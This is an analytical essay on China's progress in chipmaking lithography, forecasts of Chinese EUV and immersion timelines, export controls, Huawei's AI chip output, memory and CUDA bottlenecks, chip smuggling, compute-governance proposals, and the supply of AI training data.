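ASML makes every commercial EUV machine and 98.7% of immersion machines. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (June 2026). A rival can't simply buy from the same suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes EUV optics in a subsidiary that ASML partly owns and that works only with ASML. ASML bought Cymer, which makes its light sources, in 2013.

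ASML's customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung also helped by investing in it during the long period when EUV earned nothing. A TSMC director described TSMC's and ASML's engineers as "one team". Toolmakers need this help because many faults appear only after a factory has run thousands of wafers. ASML built a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came out in 2019. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, argues that the supply chain and three decades of data from volume production are a bigger barrier than the machine itself.

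A working EUV machine also needs special photoresists, nearly flawless mask blanks and electron-beam machines to write the masks, according to the analyst Paul Triolo's *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026). An Intel subsidiary and the Japanese company NuFlare lead in making these mask writers, and no Chinese company is known to make a comparable one.

System integration, learning and complements therefore all favour ASML. But China has far more money and engineers than most of the historical challengers had, so this is the hardest current test of whether those barriers can hold.

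### A forecast based on ASML's history

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used ASML's progress to estimate how long China will take to reach two milestones: mass-producing 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion machines and 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV machines. Both are on the third rung of catch-up, commercial scale.

The first method measures how long the world industry took to reach each milestone, then adds that time to the date when China's effort began. For immersion machines, China's starting point is SMEE, the state-backed toolmaker that led its lithography effort for two decades. The second method identifies which old ASML machine China's best prototype resembles, then adds the time ASML and its customers took to advance from that machine.

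| Method and milestone | Interval in the original history | Years | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, immersion | First experimental DUV tool (1988) to 7 nm production (2018) | 30 | SMEE founded (2002) | 2032 |
| Industry, immersion | ASML's first DUV tool (1991) to 7 nm production (2018) | 27 | SMEE's first comparable tool (2011) | 2038 |
| Product, immersion | 2007 machine to one capable of 7 nm (2015) | 8 | Prototype in 2025 | 2033 |
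| Product, immersion | 2007 machine to 7 nm production (2018) | 11 | Prototype in 2025 | 2036 |
| Industry, EUV | EUV consortium (1997) to 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Made in China 2025 plan (2015) | 2038 |
| Industry, EUV | EUV consortium (1997) to 5 nm production (2020) | 23 | Larger effort begins (2021) | 2044 |
| Product, EUV | 2008 demonstration tool to 5 nm production (2020) | 12 | Prototype in 2025 | 2037 |
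| Product, EUV | 2006 demonstration tool to 5 nm production (2020) | 14 | Prototype in 2025 | 2039 |

The ranges are 2032–2038 for immersion and 2037–2044 for EUV. The group treats them as starting points to adjust in light of other evidence, and argues that a forecast of either milestone in the 2020s needs strong reasons.

China's progress on immersion machines provides a check on the industry method. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, 16 years after the first experimental DUV tool and 13 years after its own first DUV tool. Adding those intervals to SMEE's two starting points predicts a Chinese immersion machine in 2018 or 2024. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing one in 2025. The later starting point, which also produces the 2038 forecast, was therefore much more accurate. However, Yuliangsheng, the company that made the machine, was only about three years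 old, so China may now be moving much faster than SMEE's history implies.

The product method's estimate depends heavily on which earlier machine is chosen as the match. The forecast matches Yuliangsheng's prototype to a 2007 machine. The Financial Times compared it to ASML's NXT:1950i, which the forecast dates to 2009, and that match would move the range to 2031–2034. A 2004 machine would give 2036–2039.

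Forecasting from ASML's history also assumes that ASML worked as fast as it could. For much of the time between 2007 and 2018, nobody was ready to make 7 nm chips, so part of those 11 years may be due more to the industry's schedule than to the difficulty of building the machine. China wants 7 nm production as soon as possible, so dates before 2032 deserve some weight, though one company's history isn't enough to determine how much.

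### Reasons to expect an earlier or later date

China already knows which approach works. ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before switching to tin, and China can skip that experiment. It can also hire people who have worked on the machines, steal documents, buy used parts and take apart the DUV machines it owns. The state will pay for work that private suppliers would consider too risky. Chinese demand could exceed 100 EUV machines a year, whereas ASML's early customers bought tens.

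AI might also help, since EUV machines run on millions of lines of code and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. The AI Futures Project considers the size of this effect a large source of uncertainty. Chinese researchers are also studying a particle accelerator as a light source, but it is a long way from a commercial machine.

The reasons for a later date mostly concern suppliers and customers. Zeiss and the German laser maker Trumpf were already world leaders before they worked on EUV, while many Chinese component makers grew out of university research. Chinese chipmakers have less experience than TSMC had, so they may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or another step spoiled a wafer. Export controls on other advanced tools make it harder still to identify the cause.

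Those chipmakers have also avoided domestic machines. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 but has sold hardly any. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics had verified the country's lithography machines, but no chipmaker had dared to run one in a factory. China is also weak in photoresist. Its suppliers had under 1% of the market for the kind that advanced immersion machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

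China's advantages mostly help it design a machine, while most of its disadvantages slow the work of making that machine reliable. China should therefore reach prototypes faster than ASML did, but save less time between a prototype and volume production. The product forecasts for EUV start from a prototype, so they already include part of the benefit of copying.

### Forecasts that use other milestones

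In 2021 CSET surveyed seven experts about when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry. Their forecasts are hard to check because "internationally competitive" could mean anything from a few export sales to parity with ASML. The survey is more useful for its ranking of what China lacked, in which the experts considered people with technical know-how about as important as the combination of investment, blueprints and machines to inspect.

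CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also from 2021, predicted that catching up would depend on access to components, subsidies, explicit knowledge, tacit know-how and chipmakers willing to test new machines. It gave no date, but it was a good guide to how China would try to catch up.

Statements by ASML's chief executives are less precise. In 2024 its CEO suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind, and in April 2025 Christophe Fouquet said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. The 2024 figure describes a technical gap, which China could close in less time if it advances faster than ASML did. ASML's leaders also have reasons to reassure investors and to discourage tighter export controls.

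Forecasting websites have had trouble with wording too. Metaculus, where volunteers forecast events, has a question about a "fully functional" Chinese EUV machine, but a single prototype might count years before chipmakers can use one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked in *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) how much of the leading toolmakers' revenue would come from China. That question was easy to settle, but it measured China's purchases rather than its progress in making its own machines.

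After studying patents on light sources and lasers, analysts at the Swiss bank UBS estimated in September 2026 that China was about where ASML had been in 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. They expect China to make immersion machines in high volume in two to five years, or 2028–2031, but expect no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade.

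UBS seems several years more optimistic than the AI Futures Project about immersion lithography, partly because the two forecast different milestones. A machine that reliably makes 28 nm chips could meet UBS's milestone without being good enough for 7 nm. Their EUV forecasts agree well. ASML's customers began mass production with EUV about 15 years after 2004, and adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041. The agreement is only weak confirmation, though, because both forecasts base their timelines on ASML's history.

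Other specialists also distinguish prototypes from production machines. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, told The Star (*China's EUV goals not likely this decade*, 2026) that China could demonstrate a single EUV system but probably couldn't develop one for high-volume manufacturing within ten years. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Both forecasts could be right, since ASML's own EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

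### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype in early 2025. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor. It had produced EUV light but no working chips, and its main weakness was that its optics were not as good as Zeiss's.

Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse engineering ASML's machines. Some worked under false names and had identity cards in those names. Two people with knowledge of the project said the work would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers. The project also used parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates were filmed taking apart and reassembling lithography parts.

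Triolo is cautious about this account, writing in American Affairs that industry observers had seen no independent proof that EUV light had been produced. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China, so most of the salvaged parts probably came from DUV machines. The wafer-positioning systems from DUV machines can be reused, but their lenses don't work with EUV light.

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reported that China's prototype lithography machine still had not exposed a wafer. Because it has never printed a chip, it has not quite reached the first stage of catching up, which is a working machine. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

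In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source and claimed that 90% of it was Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts its output at 15 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for the sources in ASML's production machines. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology had already reached about 100 watts with a different design. Langdao Silex's source is a prototype, and Li reports that it is three to five years from mass production. Even if that estimate is right, China would still need the optics and the rest of the machine.

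### The first domestic immersion machines

China is further along with immersion machines. In July 2026 a source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with staff from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, had begun producing them. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports a plan to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. The source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

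A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered five machines and that chip factories were validating them, whereas Reuters had described the deliveries as still to come. Either way, China had a prototype by 2025 and is now trying to turn it into a production tool, the second rung.

Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that building a handful of machines does not show that the machines can process thousands of wafers quickly, accurately and without breaking down. Aishengna has published no figures on speed or accuracy. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour. If Aishengna's machines processed 150 an hour and ran half the time, 20 of them would process about as many wafers as five ASML machines running 90% of the time.

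The machines also depend on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that supply delays have limited output in 2026. As with pen tips and jet engines, some of China's dependence has moved from the finished product to its components. Japan might be able to stop production of the Chinese machines even if withholding ASML's machines no longer gave the Netherlands much leverage.

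### Which forecasts have failed

| Forecast or target | Milestone | Date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMEE | First 28 nm immersion machine | Late 2022 | Missed by about three years or more |
| Chinese media reports | EUV trial production, then mass production | 2025, then 2026 | Never confirmed |
| Triolo | Mass production of domestic immersion machines | Mid to late 2027 | Open, with a few machines built |
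| Chinese government | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 | Open |
| UBS | High-volume manufacturing with immersion | 2028–2031 | Open |
| AI Futures Project | 7 nm chips at scale with immersion | 2032–2038 | Open |
| UBS | Viable EUV machine | After about 2036 | Open |
| AI Futures Project | 5 nm chips at scale with EUV | 2037–2044 | Open |

SMEE's target is the clearest failed forecast. American Affairs dates the first domestic 28 nm machine at SMIC to summer 2025, and that machine apparently came from Yuliangsheng rather than SMEE. Reports predicting EUV mass production in 2026 also look wrong.

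None of the more cautious forecasts has failed, but most of them couldn't have failed yet. A prediction of success next year is proved right or wrong much sooner than a prediction of failure for a decade, which can't be proved right until the decade ends. Counting missed forecasts in 2026 will therefore make the pessimists look better than they may deserve.

Recent events fit the AI Futures Project's forecast fairly well. The forecast put Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype where ASML was in 2007, two years before the NXT:1950i. Aishengna's plan for 20 machines in 2027 would keep China on that schedule. If Aishengna delivers them on time and chipmakers use them for ordinary production, that would be evidence for UBS's shorter timetable. Producing 7 nm chips at scale on Chinese machines before 2032 would show that the base rates predicted too slow a pace.

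Public announcements are a poor guide to China's progress. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* explains that local governments and companies exaggerate to win recognition and money from Beijing. For example, Hangzhou announced an electron-beam machine that draws very fine circuits, but it draws them point by point and is much too slow for mass production. A lack of announcements is also poor evidence of a lack of progress, because the Shenzhen laboratory hid its prototype for most of a year.

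### Servicing and the MATCH Act

China still depends on ASML to keep running the machines it already owns. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and they need spare parts and maintenance. The MATCH Act, which was introduced in Congress in April 2026 and was still a bill in August, would ban sales of immersion machines to SMIC, CXMT and three other Chinese companies, and would also ban servicing of the machines they have. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules.

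A ban on servicing ASML's machines in China would do more immediate damage than a ban on selling new ones, because the installed machines print all of China's advanced chips. Chinese factories are preparing for a servicing ban by using independent engineers and unofficial parts. It is unclear how long the machines would keep working without ASML's support, but five unproven domestic machines could not replace them.

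The ban would also remove the main reason to avoid Aishengna's machines. Analysts quoted in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) thought ASML's dominance was safe from Chinese competition unless the United States intervened. If ASML could neither sell nor service machines in China, Chinese chipmakers would have to help their domestic supplier fix the faults in its machines.

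The threat of a ban will probably lose force as Chinese machines improve. TNW notes that the immersion machines the Netherlands licenses are the ones UBS expects China to replace within five years, long before it can replace EUV. By 2031, the Dutch government could have lost much of its power to threaten China with a cut-off, even if ASML still sells far better machines.

### Why other chipmaking tools were easier

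Besides lithography machines, China is trying to replace other foreign chipmaking tools, including etching tools, which carve patterns into the wafer, deposition tools, which add thin layers, and metrology tools, which measure the results. The country, the government and many of the customers are the same for all of these tools, so China's total resources explain little of any difference in its progress between them. Domestic suppliers accounted for 35% of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association reported by Tom's Hardware.

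| Type of tool | Domestic share of purchases in China, 2025 | Chinese suppliers' share of world sales, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Etching | Over 40% | About 9% (including cleaning) |
| Deposition | Over 40% | 7% |
| Metrology | 25% | Not given |
| Lithography | 18% | 4% at most |

The world shares come from CSET's 2025 analysis, except the last, which is the remainder after subtracting the Dutch and Japanese shares. The 18% figure for lithography is probably too high. ASML made about 41% of its 2024 system sales in China, so by CSET's figures, Chinese suppliers had at most about a tenth of the Chinese lithography market that year. The industry association's count may include machines for packaging finished chips, which account for much of China's lithography business.

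System integration fits the order well. CSET describes lithography as the most complex type of tool, and China also did well in polishing tools, which are simpler. The pattern appears within deposition too. Chinese companies had about 10% of world sales of physical vapour deposition tools, but less than 1% for atomic layer deposition, the most demanding kind. CSET had already named lithography, metrology and inspection as especially serious weaknesses in 2021, so this explanation isn't based only on hindsight.

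Learning and access to customers are also consistent with the evidence, though they are hard to separate. The etching specialist AMEC had more than 5,000 etching chambers in use by the end of 2024, and its competitor Naura claims 3,000. Engineers at both companies could watch their equipment run daily in working factories. Aishengna, by contrast, plans to build 25 machines by the end of 2027.

AMEC and Naura got some of those customers because of American controls. In 2022 the United States cut the memory maker YMTC off from American toolmakers, which had supplied about half of its equipment. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that YMTC is now moving towards factories with mostly domestic tools. Meanwhile, SMIC could still buy immersion machines from ASML, and according to Triolo it had enough for its 7 nm lines. Because ASML was still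 selling to them, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to help a domestic competitor to ASML.

The low figure for lithography therefore reflects weak demand for Chinese machines as well as the difficulty of making them. If the United States had still allowed sales of American etching tools to China, and the Netherlands had stopped all sales of immersion machines in 2022, the gap between etching and lithography would probably be narrower. It probably wouldn't have disappeared, because Chinese governments had wanted domestic lithography for two decades and SMEE still couldn't make a competitive machine.

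Export controls don't fully explain China's success in other tools either. Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In the small market for tools that strip photoresist off wafers, China also benefited from an acquisition, an opportunity it didn't have in lithography. A Beijing state company bought the American manufacturer Mattson in 2016, and by 2024 China was level with Japan as the leading supplier.

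Money seems to be a smaller obstacle than finding chipmakers willing to let unreliable machines print a layer of every wafer. Aishengna's registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, would buy only about 11 of ASML's immersion machines, but the state chip fund has $47 billion and counts lithography among its priorities, so Beijing can easily afford to build more machines. Chipmakers are harder to win over because a single misaligned exposure can waste all the earlier etching and deposition on a wafer.

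## Observed evidence on AI chips

China can make AI chips without its own lithography machines. Huawei designs the chips, and SMIC prints them using machines that ASML has already delivered. They are weaker than the American company Nvidia's chips, but Chinese companies already run AI models on them. Finished chips therefore show what happens to a chokepoint after the rival has a working product.

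### Why governments control chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power, or "compute", is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI or the trained model itself. Their criteria are how easily a government can detect, measure and restrict access to each one, and how few suppliers it has.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
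|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute scores well as a chokepoint mainly because chips are physical objects. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Customs officers can count chips and stop a shipment, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can pass on a copy.

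The first three criteria describe how well a government can use a chokepoint now. Only the last, concentration, concerns how long the chokepoint will survive, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that concentration could change. They also warn that controls give buyers a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Because chips vary in computing power, analysts often measure them in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has half the computing power of an H100 and about a seventh that of Nvidia's B300. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make about 6 million. Huawei's output would then equal 750,000 H100s, and Nvidia's would be roughly 25 times as large.

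Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result, even though it is deliberately generous in assuming that Huawei will make two million chips in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's computing power would be only 4% of Nvidia's that year and 2% in 2027. Huawei had earlier planned to make fewer chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025). The company aimed to make 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside the chips, across all its models.

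The highest figure is three million AI chips a year from all Chinese designers, which American Affairs calls an upper bound. It assumes 100,000 wafers with 30 good dies on each. But the same article projects that China's advanced factories could process nearly 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so three million dies would take only about one month's capacity. The factories also have to make phone processors and other chips, but they could exceed three million AI chips a year by giving AI a larger share of their wafers.

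Thirty good dies per wafer also implies a low yield, the share of dies that work. If an AI die measures about 650 square millimetres, a standard wafer has room for about 80, so the yield would be a little under 40%. That is close to the yield the Financial Times reported for Huawei's AI chips in February 2025.

Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both the power of its chips and its total output. SMIC can't fit as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of processor circuits, but its first AI chip built this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

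Huawei is also connecting more chips. Its planned SuperPoD joins 8,192 of them. If each has half the computing power of an H100, the SuperPoD would have about 16 times the computing power of one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. However, data moves more slowly between distant chips in the SuperPoD than between chips in Nvidia's rack. Huawei is better at system integration than at making individual chips, whereas latecomers usually struggle more with integration.

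Nvidia's continued progress explains much of the gap. Huawei's newest chip would have been competitive in 2022, and staying four years behind means improving as fast as Nvidia does. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei's Ascend 960DT is now due in early 2027, three quarters ahead of plan. But Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

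China has reached the second stage of catching up in AI chips, production, but is still well short of the third, supplying most of what its own buyers need. American Affairs argues that the American chokepoint strategy has already failed because Chinese officials and companies responded so effectively. That conclusion is premature for AI chips, though it is reasonable for China's toolmakers, whose sales have grown quickly.

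### The memory shortage

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI processor, as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate the HBM market. The United States tightened controls on sales of advanced HBM to China in December 2024, so China has no independent supplier.

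CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is trying to fill the gap. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October that CXMT planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the type that brings in most of the industry's HBM revenue. Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, the memory performed more like the previous generation.

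Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips, so small differences in quality multiply, as in Kremer's model. Suppose a stack has eight layers and all of them must work. A 25% yield means each layer succeeds about 84% of the time, and a 70% yield means about 96%. CXMT would have to cut its failures per layer by almost three-quarters to match SK Hynix. Real factories test chips before stacking them, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the gap between CXMT and SK Hynix at each step is probably smaller than the gap between their overall yields.

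CXMT can start production now because its customers have few alternatives, whereas a company in an open market might wait for better yields. Chinese chipmakers also buy HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price. Reuters reports that Huawei and three competitors have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50% as memory costs have risen.

According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying where it came from, so its chips may depend on foreign memory even if they are designed and made in China.

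### Can Chinese developers manage without CUDA?

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is the main complement protecting Nvidia's chips. Since 2007, researchers and companies have built a huge stock of code and tools for it. Engineers have to adapt that code before it will run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and a poor adaptation can waste much of a chip's computing power. Huawei wants Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

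Running a finished model is an easier test of a chip than training one, because it repeats a fairly fixed set of calculations that engineers can tune in advance. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the rest. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with Huawei engineers on site, technical problems forced it to return to Nvidia chips for training, though it still used Ascend chips to run the model.

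Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, have since begun to run on chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, and that developers have started training some models on domestic chips. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, describes a reported DeepSeek plan to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That would use about a tenth of Huawei's expected 2026 output. Training a leading model there would be much stronger evidence that China can do without CUDA than running one would.

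So far, CUDA seems to have delayed Chinese developers more than it has stopped them. Large AI companies employ engineers who can rewrite software, and they don't need a regulator's approval to change chips, as an airline does to change engines. Universities and small companies will find switching harder. Nvidia has long argued that selling to China keeps developers there on American software. The argument is sound, but those sales also give China the computing power that the controls are supposed to withhold.

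### Licensed sales, smuggling and rented chips

China can also get around the controls without catching up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, when Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips. Most of these Nvidia chips were models such as the H20, which Nvidia had weakened to stay within American limits. Smugglers probably brought in tens of thousands more.

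American policy on these sales has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, which halted sales. That summer it agreed to issue licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25%.

By then China was discouraging purchases. InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia* cites a September 2025 Financial Times report that China's internet regulator had ordered leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders. A year later, Hart wrote that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even when licences were available.

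Market share is a poor measure of catch-up here because the US and Chinese governments have both restricted Nvidia's sales. Huawei could win most of the Chinese market while its customers still had far fewer chips than they wanted. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese companies will take nearly the whole market. China appears to be giving up computing power now to build an industry that foreigners can't cut off, much as Clayton and colleagues' model predicts.

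Smuggling has become much larger. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip accounts for about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is about 750,000 chips. Even if each had only the computing power of an H100, together they would match Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. The total is one research firm's estimate and may have built up over several years, but it casts doubt on how excludable chips are. Inspectors can find a large data centre much more easily than they can follow every chip through a chain of resellers.

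Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Ansari points out that existing controls provide no way to stop a restricted company from getting equivalent computing power through a cloud service. Renting leaves the United States with more leverage than smuggling does, because it can press a cloud company to close a customer's account but can't recall a smuggled chip. Cheap rentals also reduce the incentive to help Huawei fix its software.

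The American government has recently become stricter. Nanos and colleagues describe a new export rule and further bills in Congress, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend controls to rented computing. The stricter approach may not last. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes American policy as divided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and thinks a middle path is more likely than either. A Chinese company planning a data centre can't count on American chips under any of these policies, so it has good reason to want a domestic supplier even while Nvidia is allowed to sell.

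### What fewer chips can still do

Better algorithms weaken the chokepoint by reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

If better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given model sixfold a year, a country with a twenty-fifth of the leader's computing power could reproduce the leader's current model in just under two years. At threefold a year it would take almost three years, and at sixtyfold less than ten months. This assumes that the country learns about the new methods, or finds equally good ones, and devotes the same share of its chips to the task as the leader did. The country would still be behind, because the leader would also be using better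 methods, with 25 times the computing power.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

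An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40% of that. About 29,000 H100s could therefore complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The same run would take about 58,000 Ascend 950s, or 4% of Huawei's expected 2026 output, if Huawei's software used them as efficiently. The software is probably less efficient, but China would have enough chips for such a run even if half of the chips' computing power were wasted.

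Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test ideas before the final training run, and most of those ideas fail. Companies also need it to serve customers and run many AI agents. A chip shortage therefore probably does less to stop China from training a good model than to limit how many ideas its researchers can test and how widely it can use that model. The shortage also encourages developers to use compute more efficiently. Hugging Face argues that scarcity likely prompted many of the innovations in Chinese open models. Developers can reduce their compute needs further by training on a stronger model's outputs.

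The chokepoint thus gives the United States a larger AI industry and a lead of perhaps a few years. It no longer seems able to delay China for long in reaching a given level of AI capability, and it may never have been able to.

### Plans to restrain AI through chips

Some researchers want governments to be able to slow or halt AI development if it becomes too dangerous. Barnett describes a plan in which countries would ban training runs above a certain size, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. The plan is practical largely because few factories make advanced chips, and few companies make the memory and lithography machines they need. If production spread to many more places, inspectors could miss some of it.

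Smuggling has already made part of Barnett's plan harder, because chips with no sales records are difficult to find. Barnett thinks tracking new production would be considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold. But better algorithms would gradually undermine the plan even if production stayed concentrated. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would reduce that to about 280 in two years. The plan therefore also restricts some AI research.

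Governments may not have the monitoring technology before China has an independent supply of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work started now, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The AI Futures Project expects China to be making 7 nm chips at scale on its own immersion machines between 2032 and 2038.

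That would matter most for a plan the United States tried to impose on China. An agreement between the two countries could survive it, since inspectors could watch a handful of Chinese factories as well as the existing ones in Taiwan and South Korea. But China would have to consent, because the United States could no longer enforce the limits by withholding chips.

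## Observed evidence on data and talent

Training data and skilled people, two other inputs to AI, cross borders much more easily than chips do.

### Five kinds of training data

Developers train AI models on at least five kinds of data. They gather public text from websites and other sources anyone can read, and pay for access to archives such as a newspaper's back issues. They also use records of what people ask a product and how they react to its answers. Doctors, programmers and other experts are paid to write example answers. For AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, developers build training environments such as a mock online shop, where a program checks whether the agent completed its task.

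| Kind of data | Who controls it | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Millions of site owners | Other public text, or rewritten versions of it |
| Licensed archives | Publishers | Other publishers' archives |
| User records | The company that runs the product | Records from a rival's own users |
| Expert-written examples | The developer that paid for them | Other experts, or a stronger model's answers |
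| Training environments | The developer that built them | Environments that a rival builds itself |

Copying doesn't use up any of these, but it can reduce what the owner earns. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for making AI companies pay for access to websites, cites a study of 68,879 Google searches. People clicked on an ordinary result 8% of the time when Google showed an AI summary and 15% when it didn't. Site owners who lose readers this way have less reason to publish freely.

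### How much public text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the world's usable public text comes to about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and forecast that developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that the leading developers are already entering a period when text, more than computing power, limits pretraining, the first stage of training.

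OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes the claim that AI models have run out of data, noting that almost all of these models learned from the public web. Companies, hospitals and governments hold a great deal of data that has never been online, although much of it is private for good reasons.

Website owners are also trying to restrict AI developers' access to some public text. According to *terms.txt*, the share of tokens in large web collections whose owners told AI crawlers to stay away rose from almost nothing in April 2023 to more than 5% in April 2024. On the most actively maintained sites, it was over a quarter. Owners usually make this request in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used collection, but they often contradicted the sites' robots.txt files.

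Losing 5% of 300 trillion tokens would matter little, though losing the best-maintained sites would matter more. The restrictions mainly affect developers that obey them and haven't already copied the text.

Some publishers exempt AI companies that pay them from their crawler blocks. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that the Wall Street Journal, Le Monde, Bild and several other newspapers admitted OpenAI's crawlers while explicitly blocking others. These deals give OpenAI an advantage over its American as well as its Chinese competitors.

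### How well synthetic text substitutes

Developers can also add to their training data by having a model write new text. *RePro* (2025) reports that they already do this widely in the later stages of training, to teach mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. Using synthetic text for pretraining is harder, because it tends to be less varied than human writing and less faithful to it.

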